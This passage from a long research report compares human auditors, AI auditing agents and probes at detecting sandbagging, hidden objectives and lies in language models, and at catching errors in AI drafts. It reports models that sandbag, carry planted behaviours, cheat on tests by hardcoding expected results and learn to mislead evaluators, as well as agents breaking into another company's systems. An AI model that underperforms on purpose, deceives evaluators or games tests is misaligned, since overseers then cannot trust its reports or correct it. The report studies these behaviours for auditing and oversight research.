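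They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging, and the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for a sandbagger, 0 for a harmless model).

| Model | Truth | First phase | Squared error | Second phase | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 0.85 | 92% | 0.85 |
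| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 0.56 | 96% | 0.00 |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 0.83 | 49% | 0.24 |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 0.00 | 49% | 0.26 |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.63 | | 0.45 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. Someone who answered 50% for every model would score 0.25, and the team did worse than that in both phases.

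Taylor and colleagues say in a footnote that the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded figures of 90% or more. Exaggeration makes the Brier score worse but can't explain the first result. If the team had given the same lower figure to all four models it rated above 90%, and kept Cedar at 25%, its score would still have been 0.26 at best. The team had also written that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

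The one correct verdict in the first phase was partly luck. The team gave Oak a 75% chance of sandbagging on the hacking exercises, where it was sandbagging, but a 92% chance on a set of reasoning puzzles, where it wasn't.

Five models are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, though. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one right 19% of the time. Only one blue team took part, and both sandbagging models were based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The game shows that competent people can fail at this task even with a good deal of time and access, but it doesn't show how often they would.

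### How harmless models came to look guilty

The main sign of sandbagging is wrong answers, which weak models also give, so the blue team looked for mistakes that seemed deliberate. This had worked quite well in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models, where the team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the three harmless models. In the final game, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers.

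The team also found many apparent signs of sandbagging in the harmless models. One of these, Yew, was a copy of the small reference model, which the team knew was harmless, and had been altered only to appear larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, for sandbagging. It put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%.

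The team also used language models to read the answers, and they were just as suspicious. One of them noted that Baobab had scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions, and suggested that the model had aimed for almost exactly half to avoid looking either strong or weak. (The reference model had scored about 30%.)

Most of the first-phase verdicts came from a different test. The team gave each model a range of prompts and looked for unexpected improvements, reasoning that a sandbagging model has hidden ability that a prompt could release. But harmless models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. Each harmless model responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the reference model to judge how much improvement was normal. Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models.

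Training worked better. In the second phase, the team trained a model on a single correct solution to one test question and measured how much its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the team raised its estimate from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before trying this on Yew at all, or on Oak with the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that the training would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

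Even this method produced false alarms. Baobab's score on the science questions went up by ten points, and so did the reference model's on some of the reasoning puzzles. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was hiding an ability or nobody had drawn that ability out before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting it.

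### Why the team gave the probes little weight

The probes were arguably the best method available in the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tests and at two layers, compared with ordinary conversation and the reference model. No other model's scores were raised so consistently. Taylor and colleagues say the team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying on the probes, but did not trust them enough.

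It had several reasons:

- The probes reacted to odd habits. Baobab and Oak both used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and the scores jumped when they did. The team could see this happening but had no clean way to subtract it.
- Maple's scores were too high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared after the game, when the researchers used a larger and more varied set.
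- Oak's probe did not work. The team checked each probe by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether the deception score rose, and on Oak it didn't. That check at least kept the team from being misled by Oak's scores.
- Nobody could say what the probes were detecting. They passed a test on held-out statements, but those were simple true and false sentences, very unlike a science exam or a hacking exercise.

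Maple's case shows the importance of the third step in building a probe. A threshold or baseline taken from the wrong kind of ordinary text makes a harmless model look deceptive, just as a threshold set on long passages gives wrong results on short ones.

Flagging only the model with the most consistently raised scores would have beaten the team, classifying four of the five models correctly and missing only Oak. But the team could not have known to use that rule, and the game didn't allow arguments that compared the unknown models with each other. Nobody fitted the probes to known sandbaggers or set a cutoff score in advance, so the game doesn't compare people with a classifier in the way that the lie-detection experiments did.

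The team's caution also differs from algorithm aversion, because the auditors had no record of the probes' accuracy on earlier cases. The AI Security Institute wrote in a later summary that probes are useful for identifying sandbagging but can be fragile and easily confused.

### The game that most teams won

Auditors did much better in an earlier game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025. A red team trained a model to pursue a secret objective, which was to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

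Differences in access seem to explain why one team failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the successful auditors as having the model's weights and training data, and the others as having only an API, which let them send prompts and read replies as a customer would. Because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data, we can't tell from its failure which mattered more.

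The sandbagging game weakly suggests that access to the training data made the difference. Its blue team had the weights of all five models but was not allowed to see the red team's training data. Auditors can sometimes read the answer almost directly in training data, while they have to interpret activations.

The auditors' task also differed between the two games. Marks's game included no harmless models, so the auditors had to work out what the model was hiding, with no risk of flagging a harmless one. Taylor's team had to decide whether each model was hiding anything, and most of its mistakes in the first phase were false positives.

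Hidden behaviour is also easier to find when a model hasn't been trained to conceal it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor examined five models. Anthropic's researchers had trained three of them to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. The pair caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

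Outside auditors rarely get the access that Marks's winning teams had. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

### Automated auditors

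Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Researchers have therefore started to replace the team with a language model that questions the target and uses the auditing tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report, describes an agent that succeeded in 42% of its attempts at the challenge Marks's teams had faced. That is lower than the human teams' three out of four, but four teams are too few for a firm comparison.

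For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to test such agents on. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, which it usually doesn't admit to. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and inventing citations about AI safety. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

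| The auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With many text openings, written by a helper model, for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| With summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| With answers from a version of the target pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

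On the easiest models, five tools for inspecting the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models most resistant to confessing, the tools made the agent perform slightly worse.

Sheshadri and colleagues examined why useful evidence often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't gather it. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could have asked the target to continue a text, it never did. Sometimes a tool misled the agent. Versions of the target pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For example, one target cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about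 coding.

Like the agent, the blue team in the sandbagging game had trouble telling evidence from noise. It saw Cedar's raised deception scores and still cleared the model. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model might narrow the gap for the agent, and auditing agents built on models from late 2026 could well do better than these figures.

*AuditBench* has no human auditors, so it can't show whether people would find more of the behaviours than AI agents do. It also has no harmless models. Since every model has a hidden behaviour, an agent that makes ten guesses about one isn't penalised for the nine that are wrong. In practice, an auditor who accused a harmless model nine times would soon lose credibility.

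A newer method might help auditors determine whether a model has a hidden behaviour they suspect. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small part of a model on examples that openly show the behaviour and measure how fully the model picks it up. A model that already has the hidden tendency should learn faster. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model they were made from. But the auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour and needs a suitable model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

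### Probes and unfamiliar kinds of lie

A probe's success depends mostly on whether the lies it is tested on resemble those it was trained on. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used similar lies for both. They had six models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and fitted probes to the activations at the end of each argument. The probes were close to chance on the smallest models, 70% to 80% accurate on the larger ones, and more than 90% accurate on the best.

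In that experiment, the models lied because the researchers told them which answer to defend. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture real deception. They compared the probes with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, which read and judged the arguments, but they did not ask any people to do the same.

*Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, with an AUC of 1. But every lie in the data followed a long request to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may have learned to recognise the request rather than the lies. The classifiers trained on hotel reviews had the same weakness.

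Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on simple factual statements. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of lies and honest answers that the probes had not been trained on.

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each collection, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

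The last figure is an upper limit, because an auditor can't pick the best probe after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The activations therefore contain the information, but a probe detects it reliably only when trained on labelled lies of the same kind.

Results also varied widely around the average. The standard probe had an AUC of 0.984 when the model had openly been told to deceive someone, but only 0.374 on one collection in which it lied under pressure. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, which is close to guessing, although earlier researchers had reported more than 0.96 for the same type of probe on their own sandbagging test. The blue team used this type of probe too, so it had good reason to be unsure whether its probes would work on its five models.

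The wording of the instructions used in training accounted for about 71% of the variation between 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception worries it most and build a probe for that. This may be good advice for monitoring a known risk, but it is less useful to an auditor who doesn't know which hidden behaviour to look for.

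*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies that vary in subject and in the model's reason for lying. Existing detectors failed on some kinds, particularly those that can't be identified from the text of the conversation alone. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four parts of the collection. The table shows results for their logistic regression probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The probe's training data included 1,000 examples from a set of fabricated answers. The last column gives the AUC of a probe trained on lies of the same kind, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

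| What the model lies about | AUC, earlier layer | AUC, later layer | Fitted to the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

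An AUC of 0.13 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.87, but an auditor without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues note that *Liars' Bench* found a similar AUC of 0.12 for another model, a Llama, on the same kind of lie. They think refusing to share dangerous knowledge may change the activations in the opposite direction from an ordinary fabrication. More complicated probes didn't consistently do better.

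A more varied training set didn't help either. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa and colleagues added omissions and exaggerations to the fabrications, but the full mixture was never the best choice for any of the four parts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that probes failed on unfamiliar lies, such as telling users what they want to hear, but a probe trained on every kind of lie did well on all of them. The results probably differ because only the second paper's training set included the kinds of lie its probe was later tested on.

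*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published probes on answers given in character and found that the probes differ mainly in their training data. Role-play is known to cause false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues cite work in which probes flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, possibly because they had learned to distinguish reciting facts from making things up.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more access, more data and larger probes, using simulated lie detection on four large models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little. More queries and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lie the probe was not trained on, more access did not always help, but larger probes still did.

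None of these comparisons between probes included people who judged the same answers. A person who only reads the replies would probably do badly on the lies where the probes failed worst, because "I don't know how to do that" looks the same whether or not it is true. *Liars' Bench* tested separately what each model knew, and labelled a denial as a lie if it contradicted the result. An auditor who can question the model could do the same without access to the activations, by asking about the knowledge in a harmless setting and comparing the two answers.

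## Specialists checking AI answers and drafts for errors

An AI system can give a wrong answer without lying or sandbagging, and a specialist who checks the answer often knows enough to spot the error. In their usual work, doctors rarely have to judge whether an X-ray is synthetic, but when they check a draft reply to a patient, they only have to decide whether the medical advice is right. If domain expertise helps people find hidden properties of AI output, it ought to help them find these errors.

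### Doctors editing replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use language models to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. A doctor can send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes their team's 2025 experiment, in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 such drafts in a simulation.

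Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor caught all four. These figures imply that the other 19 together caught at most 22 of the 76 errors they were shown, or 29%.

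Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The researchers suggest explanations from earlier work on automation. One is automation bias, which means relying too heavily on a machine's output. Another is automation complacency, which means checking the output less carefully as it proves reliable. This could have happened here because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no such error. A plausible draft may also make it harder to think of a different diagnosis.

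The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. Neither Biro and Ratwani nor Medical Economics mentions a comparison group that answered the same messages without drafts, and a doctor who hadn't kept up with vaccine guidance might have given outdated advice even without a draft. They also don't mention whether anyone warned the doctors about errors, limited their time, or let them look things up, or whether any classifier checked the same drafts.

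In the lie-detection experiments, people instead overruled a good classifier too often. Both groups may have been making the easier choice, though. A judge who overrules a "lie" verdict avoids accusing someone, and a doctor who accepts a draft avoids writing a reply.

### Drafts in everyday use

In practice, clinicians use the drafts less than this experiment might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. When clinicians had the tool in their real inboxes, they used 12% to 36% of the drafts, and in one study they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use, with almost all drafts needing edits.

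When doctors ignore a draft, they also avoid its errors. In one study that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients risked severe harm or death. If doctors used every draft and caught a third of these errors, about 47 of every 1,000 replies would be dangerous. If they used a random fifth of the drafts and caught the same share of errors, the number would fall to about nine. But doctors don't choose drafts at random. They may discard the worst ones, so the errors most likely to get through are those in drafts that look fine.

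Checking also takes time. In another study, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, using a tool researchers built to compare AI drafts with real replies.

Omissions can be hard to find because everything in the draft may be correct. Biro and Ratwani also tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Two pairs, each a doctor and a researcher playing the patient, read out 11 scripts. The scribes produced 44 notes with 127 errors, and the most common error was leaving out something mentioned in the script. A reader who wasn't at the consultation can't tell from the note that something is missing, and even the doctor who was there has to remember it.

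### Experts told to expect plagiarism

A clear, sensible research proposal can still be plagiarised. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in language technology to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The researchers worked in their own areas of expertise. The paper mentions no fixed time limit, but it says the experts probably missed some cases because their time was limited.

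The 50 documents included 36 new proposals written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 examples that earlier studies had published to show what AI could do. Experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the earlier papers' authors to check.

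Those authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including 5 of the 14 published examples. The share rises to 36% if we add the cases where nobody could reach the authors.

The authors' replies also give a rough estimate of how often the experts were wrong. The authors replied about 18 documents that had received a 4 or 5 and lowered six of the scores below 4, upholding two-thirds of the accusations. If the same share of the unanswered accusations was right, the true figure for these 50 documents would be about 32%, plus any cases the experts missed. The test included no human-written proposals, so we don't know how many of those the same experts would have accused.

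Being told to look for plagiarism probably helped the experts find it. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. One of those proposals suggested measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The expert in the new study recognised this graph as the "weighted adjacency matrix" from a 2023 paper, renamed, and that paper's authors agreed. The first reviewers, also specialists, had not noticed, but they were scoring novelty and feasibility, and nobody had asked them to look for a source.

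Gupta and Pruthi ran two automated tools on the 12 confirmed cases. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million scientific papers, suggested the right source for one. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none. The comparison favours the human experts, because the set contains only cases they had already found.

A larger test, without experts, found failures in the software. Researchers had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and measured how many a language model recognised as plagiarised.

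| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the original, so most of the difficulty is in finding the original. The test cannot measure a false-positive rate because all 480 proposals were plagiarised.

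A much simpler classifier, a logistic regression using only the words in titles, distinguished AI-written proposals from human papers with 94.2% accuracy. This doesn't show whether a proposal's idea was stolen.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Developers often train language models on human approval. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people overlook some errors, this training could favour answers that contain them.

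Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming. For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, who had the passage but only three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Both groups knew the model's answers might be wrong, since their job was to judge whether they were correct, and they earned more for correct judgments.

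The researchers compared answers from before and after training. They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on verdicts from evaluators with no time limit and the other on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
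|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed evaluators | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. Wen and colleagues call the last two columns false-positive rates because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. When the hidden property is an error, these are miss rates. On the reading task, evaluators caught between 53% and 59% of wrong answers before the model was trained and between 30% and 35% afterward. With the first reward model, their verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

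After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, which did no better. They adapted one that had an AUC of 0.993 at detecting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. On the model they trained themselves, the probe was little better than guessing, even with the best of many settings, possibly because that model did not internally represent its programs as faulty.

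Later work has cast doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a comment under *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen defends the setup as realistic. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

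The bugs affect how the models came to produce these answers, but people still read the answers and accepted them. The study is still some evidence that wrong answers can become harder to detect without becoming rarer, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

### Asking the same question ten times

A statistical detector can look for errors without any knowledge of the subject. The method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) is based on the fact that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question often gives a different answer each time. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic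 Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes them to training that rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance.

The method has three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, allowing some randomness in its choice of words. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model makes this decision.
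3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. (This is the simpler version. The main one weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, and performs about the same.)

Suppose that eight of the ten answers mean the same thing and the other two each mean something else. Then

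H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64

If the answers split into groups of four, three and three, then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector would flag only the question whose answers differ in meaning.

The score measures uncertainty about the question, not whether a particular answer is true. The group of eight may be wrong, and the group of four may well be correct, in which case flagging one of its answers would be a false alarm.

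Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its average AUC was 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, which shows how much variation in wording can obscure agreement. A logistic regression fitted to the model's activations, in effect a linear probe for correctness, scored 0.687 even though it was trained on labelled examples. It did worse on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to labelled errors.

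For longer texts, the method splits the text into separate claims. A language model then writes questions that each claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, the method worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. A model that learned vaccine guidance that has since changed could give the same outdated advice ten times out of ten and score 0, just as it would for correct advice. The same goes for popular misconceptions, systematic mistakes in reasoning and deliberate lies. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly warns that a model can be statistically confident in an invalid explanation.

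The method can also raise false alarms by grouping answers too finely. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the detector treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a safety check in hospitals. The method might catch an arbitrary dose, but it would struggle with omissions, because it splits a text into claims and generates questions only about those claims. We also don't know whether it would do better than a doctor. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with other automated methods, not with specialists looking for the same errors.

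### Language models as code reviewers

However, people and models reviewed the same faulty programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques.

The human reviewers had better conditions than Wen's evaluators. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They knew they were supposed to find problems, and they could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. Both models still caught substantially more of the added bugs than the reviewers did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time.

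CriticGPT had trained mostly on code with bugs added in this way, which gave it an advantage. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques in 63% of comparisons, less often than on added bugs. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training, also caught more of the added bugs than the contractors did. The contractors who added the bugs were asked to pick ones that a model critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for the models.

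The models also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more complaints about trivial problems. A longer list of suspected problems is more likely to include the real one, so adding comments is like lowering a threshold. McAleese and colleagues could raise or lower this threshold by favouring critiques with fewer or more comments. Human reviewers caught fewer bugs, which the researchers attribute mainly to their making fewer comments. The researchers rank gaps in domain knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, as the second reason and the difficulty of the bugs as the third.

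In another condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique and edited it, much as doctors edit a draft reply. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false complaints. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. They may have had little to add, or they may have overlooked what the critique left out, since missing material is harder to notice than a mistake on the page, as with AI scribes.

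The critic also found errors in ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When contractors checked answers in which it had reported a problem, 24% contained one that substantially lowered the rating. A second person working without critiques lowered the rating that far only 6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general.

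These models are from 2024, and newer ones can review much larger codebases. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* had Claude Fable 5 look for bugs in the code from Wen's study. It reported shortened inputs and several possible mistakes in the training program, none of which the commenter had checked. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that someone with enough knowledge still has to work out which reported bugs are real.

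### Errors that subject knowledge can expose

Knowing the subject is enough to recognise some errors on reading, while others require the reader to consult something outside the text.

| Error | What exposes it | How many people caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Medical knowledge | 25% of doctors |
| Urgent signs of a blood clot overlooked | Medical knowledge | At most 35% of doctors |
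| Outdated vaccine advice | Current guidance | At most 35% of doctors |
| Wrong answer about a long passage | The passage | 30% to 35% of cases, after training |
| Program that fails on difficult inputs | Harder tests | 52% of cases, after training |
| Method copied from an earlier paper | The earlier paper | Unknown, because the total is unknown |

Domain expertise should have helped most in the first two rows, but most doctors still missed the errors. Subject knowledge may be necessary to catch such errors, but it isn't enough. The 15 of 20 primary-care doctors who missed ketoacidosis probably knew its signs but didn't apply that knowledge to a draft that already offered a reasonable explanation.

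When people can find an error only by checking a source, expertise mainly helps them decide where to look. A specialist in language technology may remember a 2023 paper that uses a draft's method under another name, which a general reader would be unlikely to think of searching for. But even a specialist can't work out what a patient said in a consultation if the notes leave it out.

Knowing how AI systems fail also shows a reviewer which parts of a fluent text need checking. Gupta and Pruthi cite research in which 78% to 90% of the papers that language models cited without a search tool did not exist. A reviewer who knows this will look up every reference, including those with plausible titles and real authors. The reviewer might also ask the model the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, an informal version of semantic entropy, while knowing that consistent answers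 can still be wrong.

It is unclear how much each kind of knowledge contributes. Wen and colleagues note that they did not study evaluators of different ability, and Gupta and Pruthi had no lay readers for comparison. To measure how much domain expertise helps, researchers would have to give the same faulty drafts to specialists and non-specialists, with the same warning, time and access to sources.

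## The conditions that decide whether people or classifiers do better

Most of the primary-care doctors missed dangerous advice in AI drafts, although they presumably knew the medicine. Five frequent users of language models, voting together, were right about 299 of 300 articles. Psychologists have long tried to explain why groups of experts differ this much, and their explanations also fit many of the AI cases.

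### Regular environments and prompt feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein drew on opposite experiences of expert judgement. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would do, even after the training school's results showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they saw a problem. Their plans tended to work because they recognised patterns from more than ten years of fires.

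Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some could tell that a baby had a serious infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers lack valid cues because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

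Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the task matters as much as the person. Researchers who found that experts performed poorly had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found that experts performed well had studied fields like physics, where the material stays the same. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of his lists, livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors do badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others.

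An AI-written article doesn't change while someone reads it, but the models that write these articles change every few months, so a reader's experience can go out of date.

Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two situations. When the cues are very weak, people miss them or use them inconsistently. When the cues are very strong, nearly everyone is right almost every time, and people do worse than algorithms only because their attention sometimes lapses. Lie detection fits the first situation. The AI articles come close to the second, since a vote among the strong readers removed almost all of their mistakes. Detecting blood clots, which doctors and the Wells score did about equally well, falls somewhere in between.

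### Valid cues that people can't perceive

The results for synthetic medical images are harder to explain this way. A trained detector did far better than specialists, so the images contained strong cues that the specialists weren't using. Kahneman and Klein knew of no study in which clinicians had missed a highly valid cue that a formula used. They thought such a miss was unlikely because people with enough experience and feedback usually find simple, valid cues.

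The specialists may have lacked that experience. But some of the detector's cues were in the pixel noise, and more practice might not make those visible to anyone. The output must therefore contain valid cues that the judge can perceive.

People also sometimes notice what software misses. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports 10,000 human ratings for each of several programs that hide a signal in pictures. Two of the programs scored well on automatic measures of image quality but badly with people, who saw obvious blemishes that barely affected the automatic scores, especially when the blemishes were small.

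### How many examples it takes to learn a cue

Feedback helps only when there is something to learn from it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. A rough calculation shows how much this matters for lies. To have an 80% chance of showing that a cue is real, at the usual 5% significance level, someone needs about

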